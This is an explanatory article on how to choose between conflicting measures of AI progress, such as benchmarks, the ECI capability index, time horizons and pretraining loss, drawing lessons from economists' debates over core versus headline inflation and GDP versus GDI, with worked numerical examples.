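# Choosing between conflicting measures of the pace of AI progress

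## The measures of AI progress and how they disagree

Measures of AI progress track how capable AI models are and how quickly that capability grows. Researchers and companies use scores on single tests, indices that merge many tests, the length of task a model can finish, its accuracy at predicting text, and records of the work AI does inside companies. All of these measures show models improving, but in early December 2026 they differed on whether the improvement had recently sped up.

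The largest speed-up appeared in figures from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predicted a fixed body of computer code after only their initial training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by three staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. METR also judged that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had sped up by a smaller amount and was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of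 the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of that judgement.

Two broader capability indices, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, showed no change of pace to match OpenAI's. On 5 December three METR researchers offered a tentative explanation, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which the indices reflect but the prediction error does not.

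### What each measure records

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Academic groups, evaluators and AI developers all publish benchmarks. Two well-known ones are FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models try to fix faults in real software. A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, gives GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 as an example of two models too far apart for one benchmark to compare. The weaker model fails nearly every task, and as models improve, the benchmark becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

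A composite index gets around this by estimating one capability score for each model from its results on many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the AI models together, so AI models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. The best-known public example is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It is measured in points, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which adds many internal benchmarks and unreleased models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, introduced a third index, MCI.

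A time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take, and METR publishes the standard series. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long GPT-5 works unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the set of tasks it was then using. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

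Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any further training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.9 gives 0.11, so lower is better. The overall loss, also reported as log-perplexity, is the average over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their curves, but each used its own text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring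 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Records of real work come from the companies that build and use the models, and these records have no common unit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, a figure that appears in METR's *Notes*. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally more progress, and a METR researcher uses an economic model in the *Notes* to estimate from that eightfold rise that individual researchers became more than twice as productive.

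### Frontier trend, slope and trend break

Most claims about pace concern the frontier, meaning the best model available at each date. To find the frontier trend, analysts fit a line through the scores of only those models that beat every earlier one on release. The slope of the line is the gain per year, and a trend break is a date when the slope changes. Three scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* illustrate the arithmetic.

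| Release date | Best model at that date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 110.0 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

From January 2022 to April 2024, the frontier rose 17.3 points in 2.2 years, or about 7.9 points a year. From April 2024 to November 2025, it rose 26.7 points in 1.6 years, or about 16.6 points a year. The rate roughly doubled, so April 2024 counts as a trend break. Epoch AI's own analysis gives nearly the same result, a 90% speed-up in that month.

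The agreement is partly luck. If the calculation starts less than seven weeks later, with GPT-3.5 at 118.6 points, the earlier slope falls to 4.2 points a year and the speed-up looks fourfold. The early scores are also very uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Megatron-Turing runs from 94 to 127. For these reasons, analysts fit lines to many models instead of joining a few points, and a claimed break in the trend deserves suspicion if it depends on two or three models.

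A break in slope also differs from a one-off jump, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. The two can happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, brought a jump in performance and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

Analysts usually describe the growth of time horizons with a doubling time instead of a slope, because horizons have grown exponentially. If the best available horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. METR's older estimate of seven months therefore implies growth of about 3.3 times a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace, early in 2026, at about ten times a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly three and a half months. Halving the doubling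 time squares the yearly growth factor, so revising it by a few months can greatly change the horizon expected a year later.

### Level, rate, and change of rate

People who argue about AI progress are often arguing about different quantities. Some disputes concern the level of capability, or how good models are at one moment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with the results OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

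A gap that wide matters a great deal to anyone deciding which jobs to hand to an AI, but it need not affect the measured rate of growth. If a test overstates the horizon 33-fold at every date, the doubling time is still right, because the error cancels when one reading is divided by another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, supports this for at least one source of error, the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. It found that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, the doubling time could also be wrong, but the reanalysis lacked the data to test this.

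The error stops cancelling if it grows over time, and Naam argues that it is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. This disagreement about rate is more serious for forecasters than the 33-fold gap, though four months is a short record.

Comparing rates between different measures is harder still. ECI rises in points per year, horizons in doublings, and loss falls in units of log-probability, and there is no agreed way to convert one into another. Analysts can, however, compare each measure with its own past. The "seven times" for OpenAI's loss and the "twice" for Anthropic are both such ratios, so the dispute of December 2026 is mainly about whether the rate has changed.

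Loss and the indices had disagreed before. In 2024, the ECI frontier sped up while OpenAI's loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models released about a year apart with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. In 2026, the loss showed a sharp break, but ECI and MCI did not. Because loss and the indices can change separately, the lack of a break in the indices is weak grounds for dismissing the loss figures, but those figures are also weak grounds for claiming that capability in general has sped up sevenfold.

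A single company's trend can also differ from the industry's. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), split the ECI record by company and found that OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. On that reading, each company sped up once, at a different time, and the industry's frontier did not speed up twice. Anthropic's slope could then double without changing the industry's trend, at least while Anthropic is catching up with the leader.

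### Why governments and laboratories need a rate

The rate of progress determines how much time a government has to act. Suppose a regulator wants a rule in force before time horizons reach eight times their present length, which is three doublings. The regulator has 21 months if each doubling takes seven months, but only 10.5 if each takes 3.5. A rule that takes 18 months to write and pass would be three months early at the slower pace and 7.5 months late at the faster one.

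Laboratories face the same problem when planning safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. The pace of progress determines how long a laboratory has to get its monitoring ready before it reaches a limit. On OpenAI's loss curve, a given drop in loss now takes about a seventh of the time it used to, but a laboratory that planned by ECI would have seen no comparable reason in 2026 to bring its schedule forward.

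Forecasters care most about a change in the rate of progress because it might indicate the cause. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict a dramatic speed-up once AI agents automate AI research, with many years of progress happening in months. A steady trend, however steep, gives little sign of whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development in this way. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling at Anthropic, measured on AECI, as moderate evidence that such a process could sustain itself, partly because progress sped up while the growth of training compute did not. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold the process back.

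## How economists separate trend from noise in inflation

Economists have argued since the 1970s about how to tell a lasting change in inflation from a passing one. As with AI, several measures give different readings, and a central bank has to act before anyone knows which one is right. Unlike people measuring AI progress, economists have more than 600 months of data since 1970, so they can check each measure against later inflation.

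Headline inflation is the average price rise across everything in a standard basket of goods and services, with each item weighted by its share of spending. The two main US versions are the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, aims for 2% inflation on the PCE index.

A core measure removes some prices to try to show the lasting trend, which economists call underlying inflation. The most common one leaves out food and energy. *Measuring U.S. Core Inflation* (Ball, Leigh and colleagues, 2021) traces this choice to the 1970s, when food and energy prices caused large swings in the headline rate.

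Other core measures remove the items whose prices changed most in a given month. Brookings' *What are trimmed mean and median inflation rates?* explains how two regional Federal Reserve banks calculate them. For a trimmed mean, statisticians sort all the items by price change, drop a fixed share of spending from each end and average the rest. The Dallas Fed drops the bottom 24% and the top 31% of PCE spending, while the Cleveland Fed drops 8% from each end of the CPI. A weighted median drops everything except the item in the middle, with half of spending on either side.

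### A basket of five items

Suppose households buy five things. The price of petrol rises by 20% in the first year and then stays there, while the other prices change at a steady pace.

| Item | Share of spending | Price change, year 1 | Price change, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 10% | +20% | 0% |
| Food | 15% | +2% | +2% |
| Rent | 35% | +3% | +3% |
| Medical care | 25% | +5% | +5% |
| Electronics | 15% | −6% | −6% |

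Headline inflation in year 1 is 0.10 × 20 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 − 0.15 × 6, or 3.7%. The three items other than food and energy make up 75% of spending and contribute 1.4 percentage points, so inflation without food and energy is 1.4 ÷ 0.75, or 1.9%. A trimmed mean that drops 15% of spending from each end excludes all the electronics and petrol and a fifth of the medical care, and comes to 3.4%. The median item is rent, at 3.0%.

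| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Excluding food and energy | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Trimmed mean (15% from each end) | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Weighted median | 3.0% | 3.0% |

In year 1, the rate excluding food and energy is the best guide to where headline inflation is going. But it understates how much prices rose for households, since headline inflation averages 2.7% over the two years and this measure shows only 1.9%. The trimmed mean and the median are too high in year 2 because they leave out electronics, which get cheaper every year.

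Real figures differ just as much. The Dallas Fed's *Trimmed Mean PCE inflation rate* (2026) gives three rates for the 12 months to April 2026: 3.8% for headline PCE, 3.3% without food and energy, and 2.3% for the trimmed mean. The headline rate is nearly double the Federal Reserve's 2% target, while the trimmed mean is close to it. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, the low trimmed mean supported new Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh's view that inflation was improving, while a growing number of other policymakers thought interest rates might have to rise.

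### The case for watching core inflation

Mishkin, then a Federal Reserve governor, set out the argument for core inflation in *Headline versus core inflation in the conduct of monetary policy* (2007). He started from the claim that many large price changes do not last. If a storm damages refineries, petrol prices rise and later fall back, so headline inflation goes above its trend and then below it. In the five-item basket, if petrol returned to its old price in year 2, headline inflation would fall to about zero.

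Even a permanent rise in the oil price raises inflation only while the price is climbing. Oil went from about $30 a barrel in late 2003 to $70 by mid-2006 and stayed high. Headline PCE inflation reached 4% and then returned to around 2%. This reasoning assumes that the oil shock does not change the underlying trend, an assumption Mishkin called crucial. If people come to expect higher inflation and build it into wages and prices, the shock has "second-round effects" and the trend rises.

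The argument also depends on interest rates affecting the economy slowly. A central bank that raises rates in response to a spike in petrol prices reduces employment and inflation some time later, when the spike may already be over. It should therefore respond to the part of inflation that will still be there when its policy takes effect.

Mishkin illustrated this with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy. He simulated a rise in the world oil price of about $30 a barrel over two years, which then faded slowly. The central bank used the same rule to set interest rates in two runs, responding to core inflation in one and headline inflation in the other. When it responded to headline inflation, rates rose faster and further, unemployment went markedly higher, and the bank later had to cut rates well below their starting level. Inflation was only slightly lower than when it responded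 to core inflation.

Mishkin described controlling headline inflation as the ultimate aim and core inflation as a guide for decisions from one meeting to the next.

### Bullard's case against core

Bullard (2011), in *Measuring Inflation*, rejected most of this reasoning while he was president of the St. Louis Fed. He thought such simulations proved little because they applied a policy rule designed for core inflation to headline inflation without adjusting it. A central bank that followed the headline rate could react less to each movement. The objection applies to Mishkin's experiment, which used the same response coefficients in both runs.

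He also pointed out that a smoother measure can hide a real shock. In late 2008 and early 2009, headline inflation fell below zero as the financial crisis spread, while core inflation moved far less. A central bank that watched only core inflation would have had a weaker warning.

Bullard's strongest argument concerns prices that keep moving in one direction. Medical care prices had risen faster than the CPI for decades, and the price of computing power had fallen almost continuously. He thought energy prices might also keep rising as demand from India and China grew, in which case a measure without energy would understate inflation for many years. When households spend more on energy, they also have less to spend on other things, which pushes other prices down, so a measure without energy would include only the prices under downward pressure.

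Evidence at the time supported this. A St. Louis Fed (2007) commentary by Daniel Thornton found that headline CPI inflation ran 1.04 percentage points above core, on average, from November 2002 to August 2006, so consumers lost about 4% more purchasing power over the period than core inflation suggested. But oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $50 in early 2015, so the long climb that Bullard thought possible did not continue. Nobody in 2011 could have known from the price data alone whether the rise in energy prices was a trend or part of a long cycle.

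### Tests of a core measure

Economists judge core inflation measures mainly by whether they are stable, match headline inflation over the long run, and help predict it.

Stability is the easiest criterion to check. Ball and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of monthly CPI inflation, at annual rates, from 1985 to 2019. It was 3.06 percentage points for headline inflation, 1.42 for the standard core measure, which excludes food and energy, and 1.05 for the weighted median. Low volatility is weak evidence by itself, since a series fixed at 2% would have none. They therefore also checked how closely each measure followed slack, the amount of unused labour in the economy, which should push inflation down. The median did better than the standard core measure here too.

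Medians and trimmed means are biased over the long run when the items they drop have trends of their own. Mishkin noted that median CPI inflation was a quarter of a percentage point a year higher than headline inflation from 1992 to 2002, partly because the median item was often housing costs, which tend to rise faster than average. *Measures of underlying inflation for the euro area* (Ehrmann, Ferrucci and colleagues, 2018) found that trimmed means tended to drop telecommunication services, whose prices had been falling for years.

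Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, uses an example to show how trimming can mislead even when no item consistently rises faster than the others. Imagine an economy with three goods. Each period, one good's price rises by 5% and the other two rise by 2%, with a different good taking the large increase each time. True inflation is 3%, but an analyst who drops the highest and lowest price changes will report 2% every time. In *Reading Inflation Through the Trimmed Mean*, Rupert (2026) accepts this logic but replies that statisticians can correct a persistent bias by trimming more from one end. He also finds no such gap in the CPI, where headline inflation averaged 3.02% over three years and the trimmed mean averaged 3.01%.

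Rupert treats the trimmed mean and the headline rate as two estimates of the same thing, with the trimmed mean usually the less noisy one. In March 2026 the headline CPI rose at an annual rate of 12.6%, mostly because of petrol, while the trimmed mean was 2.4%. In June the headline fell at a rate of 4.0%, while the trimmed mean was 0.6%. The trimmed mean was far below the headline in March and above it in June, so it does not always make the central bank's record look better.

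He also tested whether the discarded prices contain early information about the trend. If they do, the gap between headline inflation and the trimmed mean should help predict future trend inflation. He found no such effect in the CPI.

The evidence that core inflation predicts headline inflation is weaker than the case for core requires. *Assessing the value of indicators of underlying inflation for monetary policy* (Catte and Sløk, 2005) compared core measures for the United States, the euro area, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada. Headline inflation tended to move towards core within 12 to 24 months. But the model built on that relationship forecast poorly on data not used to fit it, and the measures ranked differently in different economies. Mishkin himself cited other OECD work in which core inflation often moved towards headline instead.

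Results for the United States depend on the index and the period. Thornton's 2007 commentary reported that core CPI predicted headline CPI better than headline CPI itself did, but that the reverse was true for PCE. In *Core versus headline inflation again* (2011), he concluded that neither core nor headline inflation predicted medium-term inflation reliably enough to be much use to policymakers. Ball, Carvalho and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Weighted Median Inflation Around the World*, which covers 38 economies from 1990 to 2021. They found that the weighted median was more closely related to headline inflation over the following year than the standard core measure was.

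In *Extending the Range of Robust PCE Inflation Measures*, Ocampo, Schoenle and Smith (2022) built a trimmed mean for every combination of whole-number cuts from 0% to 50% at each end. They compared each one with current trend inflation, defined as the headline average over the 36 months around a given date, and future trend inflation, defined as the headline average from 13 to 24 months ahead. The table gives the typical error (root mean square), in percentage points, of headline inflation and the two official core measures from 1970 to 2022.

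| Target | Headline | Trimmed mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 2.20 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Future trend | 2.93 | 2.12 | 2.14 |

Trimming halves the error in estimating the current inflation trend but helps much less with the future trend. No trim was clearly best, because many did about equally well on average. But in a given month, those trims differed by an average of 0.59 points when the target was the current trend and 1.16 points when it was the future trend. Ocampo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the range across several good measures instead of picking one.

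The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring Inflation* (2024) gives a simpler reason not to judge core measures as forecasts. A proper forecast can use news about oil supply or government spending, so it should beat any measure of current inflation. On this view, core inflation is more useful for diagnosis, because comparing it with the headline rate shows where price pressure is coming from.

### Core measures in the inflation of 2021 to 2023

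The pandemic disrupted prices that had been stable. In April 2020, car rental prices fell at an annual rate of 89% and hotel prices at 59%. Neither is food or energy, so the standard core measure included both. Ball and colleagues found that the core measure's monthly standard deviation from January 2020 to November 2021 was 3.9 points, not far below the 4.7 points of the headline CPI. The weighted median was less than a third as volatile as headline inflation. It drifted down in 2020 and rose in 2021 as the economy recovered.

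The median and trimmed mean were steadier, but the trimmed means gave little warning. Ocampo and colleagues found that the best trimmed means for predicting future inflation did not begin to rise until inflation had peaked. Large price increases were spreading from item to item, and trimming removed many of them. The Dallas Fed, which publishes the best-known trimmed mean, analysed periods since 1960 in which the largest price increases outweighed the largest falls. In those periods, headline inflation moved towards the rate excluding food and energy, and the trimmed mean had almost no predictive value.

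The standard core measure was then misleading in the other direction. Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show headline CPI inflation falling from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2023, while core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell only from 5.9% to 4.8%. In June 2024 headline inflation was still 3.0% and core had fallen to 3.3%, so the gap had narrowed because core fell, without headline inflation rising.

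### Two estimates of one quantity: GDP and GDI

Some AI measures are better compared to gross domestic product (GDP) and gross domestic income (GDI). GDP adds up spending on everything a country produces, while GDI adds up what people and firms earn from producing it, mainly wages and profits. The two totals should be equal because every purchase is income for somebody, but in practice they differ because statisticians build them from different records. In early figures, US GDP shrank in each of the first two quarters of 2022 while GDI grew.

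GDP and GDI are two estimates of the same quantity, each with its own errors, and neither is a core version of the other, so it makes sense to combine them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes their simple average. If the errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average gives GDP a weight of *b*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the variance of GDP's error and *b* is the variance of GDI's. Suppose GDP growth is 3%, GDI growth is 1%, and GDP's error has twice the variance of GDI's. GDP then gets a weight of one third, and the combined estimate is 1.7%, compared with a simple average of 2%.

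The Philadelphia Fed's GDPplus treats true growth as an unobserved quantity that partly carries over from one quarter to the next, with GDP and GDI as two noisy readings of it. A method called the Kalman filter moves the estimate part of the way towards each new pair of readings. The result depends on assumptions about errors that nobody can observe directly. Combining the two figures also doesn't remove errors they share. For example, statisticians adjust both for inflation with the same price index, so a mistake in that index affects both.

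Among AI measures, ECI and MCI come closest to this case because both estimate general ability. An analyst could reasonably combine them after allowing for any benchmarks they share. But no accounting rule makes pretraining loss equal to ECI, and when the two diverge, as they did for GPT-4o and o3, averaging them would hide the difference.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Economists can judge a core inflation measure by how well it tracks an agreed headline rate. The Federal Reserve's target specifies the index, and household spending determines its weights. AI progress has no agreed headline measure, and no survey records how much each ability matters in the way that spending surveys record how much petrol matters. Anyone who calls an AI measure "core" therefore has to specify the broader measure it is meant to track. Otherwise, it can't be tested for long-run bias.

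Reversals are also rare in AI. A frontier trend counts only record scores, so it cannot fall as petrol prices do. The nearest equivalent to a temporary shock is a one-off jump in capability, which resembles a permanent rise in the oil price. Mishkin's reasoning still applies to such a jump, which permanently changes the level of capability but not the rate of progress.

Removing the fastest-moving part is riskier for AI than for inflation. Measured AI gains are concentrated in coding and mathematics, so trimming them as outliers might discard the lasting trend, as dropping computers would from a price index. Better coding can also speed up AI research and later raise the pace in other fields, much like the second-round effects of an oil shock. As with Waller's three goods, a median across mathematics, coding and computer use could show slow progress throughout if models improved sharply in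 a different one of these fields each quarter.

Analysts can apply the prediction test to AI progress if they first choose a target, such as the share of real research tasks that AI agents will complete a year from now. They can then check which of ECI, time horizons and loss best predicts that target on data they have not already used. Rupert's test of the gap between two measures also applies. If the sharp break in OpenAI's loss in February 2026 was an early sign of faster capability gains, OpenAI's scores on the broader indices should later start rising faster. If the loss curve returns to its old slope and those scores never speed up, the break was probably temporary or had little to do with capability.

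Analysts also need to choose their measure before they see what it shows. Employ America, a research group, criticised Warsh for adopting the trimmed mean when it gave the most convenient reading, and Brookings warned that changing measures after five years of above-target inflation could look like changing the standard to make it easier to meet. An AI company or a regulator that switched measures just as one of them showed a speed-up would invite the same suspicion.

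The main obstacle to all these tests is the shortage of data. More than 600 months of prices were not enough to show which of the top trimmed means was best, and OpenAI's loss curve includes only 13 models. Comparing AI measures is therefore unlikely to produce a clear winner soon, so the advice to publish a range applies even more to AI than to inflation.

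## Individual benchmarks and composite indices

A benchmark score is a percentage, so it cannot rise at a constant rate forever. Even if the ability of AI models grows steadily, scores on a single test rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the test saturates. Researchers usually describe this S-shape with the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a benchmark, *x* is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

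### Steady progress on a single test

Suppose the best available model gains two units of ability every year. On the same scale, Test A has a difficulty of 4 and Test B a difficulty of 8.

| Year | Ability of the best model | Score on Test A | Score on Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 98% | 50% |

Both tests were given to the same models, which improved by the same amount each year. But an analyst who followed only Test A would report a surge in years 3 and 4 and a stall in year 5, while one who followed only Test B would report almost no progress for three years and a surge in year 5.

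Converting each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), undoes the curve. Test A's five scores become −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, which form a straight line. But the conversion magnifies small errors near the ends of the range. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.04 units of ability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.7 units, about 18 times as much. On a test of 100 tasks, one lucky or unlucky answer changes the score by a full percentage point. A benchmark therefore stops being useful for measuring pace well before any model gets full marks.

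Many tests have a floor above 0% and a ceiling below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ECI, notes that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep every model below 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and later models appear to make no progress.

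AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of puzzle environments, rose most of the way from zero to 100% in eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

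That rise of about 70 percentage points isn't enough to determine how much ability the models gained, because the starting score is given only as "under 1%". In log-odds, the rise to 70.3% is 5.5 units from 1% but 7.8 units from 0.1%. Progress on such puzzles also may not have begun in March. Models could have been improving at the same rate for years while still too weak to score, like the models that take Test B in years 1 to 3.

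SWE-bench Verified lost its value for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026 because models had seen some of its problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions. These two faults distort the measured pace in opposite directions. Leaked problems make progress look too fast, because a model that has memorised a solution scores higher without being more able. Tests that reject correct solutions lower the highest score a model can reach, so progress seems to stop too early. An analyst cannot tell from the scores alone how much each fault contributes.

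Retiring a benchmark ends its record of progress. A score of 60% on the replacement has no fixed relation to 60% on the old test, so the analyst has to start a new record or find a way to link scores on the two tests.

### How ECI joins benchmarks

To estimate difficulty and ability together, Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

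Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. The slope is steep when all the tasks are about equally hard, so models go from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything over a short range of ability. A mix of easy and hard tasks makes the slope shallower, and the benchmark can then distinguish between models over a wider range before it saturates.

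The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Standard IRT uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but ECI uses only each model's average score on each benchmark because question-by-question results are not available for many benchmarks.

A small example shows how the joining works. Three models have taken two tests, and only Model Q has taken both.

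| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not taken |
| Q | 88% | 12% |
| R | not taken | 50% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes equal 1 and let the easy test have a difficulty of 0. Model P scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability is also 0. Model Q scores 88%, which puts its ability two units above the test's difficulty, at 2. On the hard test, Q scores 12%, which puts its ability two units below that test's difficulty, so the hard test has a difficulty of 4. Model R scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also 4. R is therefore four units more able than P, even though the two have no test in common.

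Abilities and difficulties have no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if an analyst adds 7 to every ability and difficulty, or halves them all and doubles every slope. Fixing the abilities of two models sets both the zero and the unit. If P is set to 130 and Q to 150, each original unit becomes 10 points, and both Model R and the hard test come out at 170.

Epoch AI did the same with real models. Ho and colleagues first fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150.

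The three-model example has four scores and four unknowns, so an exact solution exists. Real scores conflict, and the slopes are also unknown. A computer therefore searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but there are still about five for each unknown. The researchers left out models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, and Epoch AI still applies that minimum.

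In these original units, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The two models that anchor the public scale were about 0.84 units apart, so 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 ECI points a year. This average includes the slower years before the 2024 trend break.

Ho and colleagues checked the index against METR's time horizons, which were not among its inputs. Models' ECI scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model would have. FrontierMath explained 97% of the variation, but on only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get with so few. The check supports the claim that combining benchmarks removes some of the noise in each. It is weaker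 evidence that ECI measures general ability, since METR's tasks are mostly about software.

The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new, difficult test, so most of its scores fall on the flat part of the curve near zero, where a wide range of difficulties would produce almost the same scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these tests are.

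### One ability, tested under equal conditions

The calculation treats ability as a single quantity, so one model's unusual strength in a subject can change another model's estimated ability. Suppose the hard test in the example is about coding, and Model Q is unusually good at coding for its general level, so it scores 27% there instead of 12%. Q now appears to be one unit below the test's difficulty instead of two. The test's estimated difficulty falls from 170 to 160, and so does Model R's estimated ability, even though R's own results haven't changed.

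Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can describe a model's abilities and say they chose this version for its simplicity. The formula works fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham, whose analysis Ho and colleagues cite, found that general ability and a second component accounted for most of the variation in much the same data. He called the second component "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

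*Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, by the researcher who began managing ECI in May 2026, also describes the pattern as systematic. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the general ECI. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

These versions can rank the same models differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. At the recent pace of about 17 points a year, the gap between Astra's two specialist scores equals about four months of progress. These differences also affect the frontier trend, because Astra's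 release raised the frontier in mathematics and in the general index but not in software engineering.

With results for each question, an index could estimate several abilities at once. *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by Ai2, a research institute that also builds open models, is a method for using individual questions to work out which abilities a benchmark actually measures. Ho and colleagues had already named question-level data and a version of ECI that measures more than one ability as next steps.

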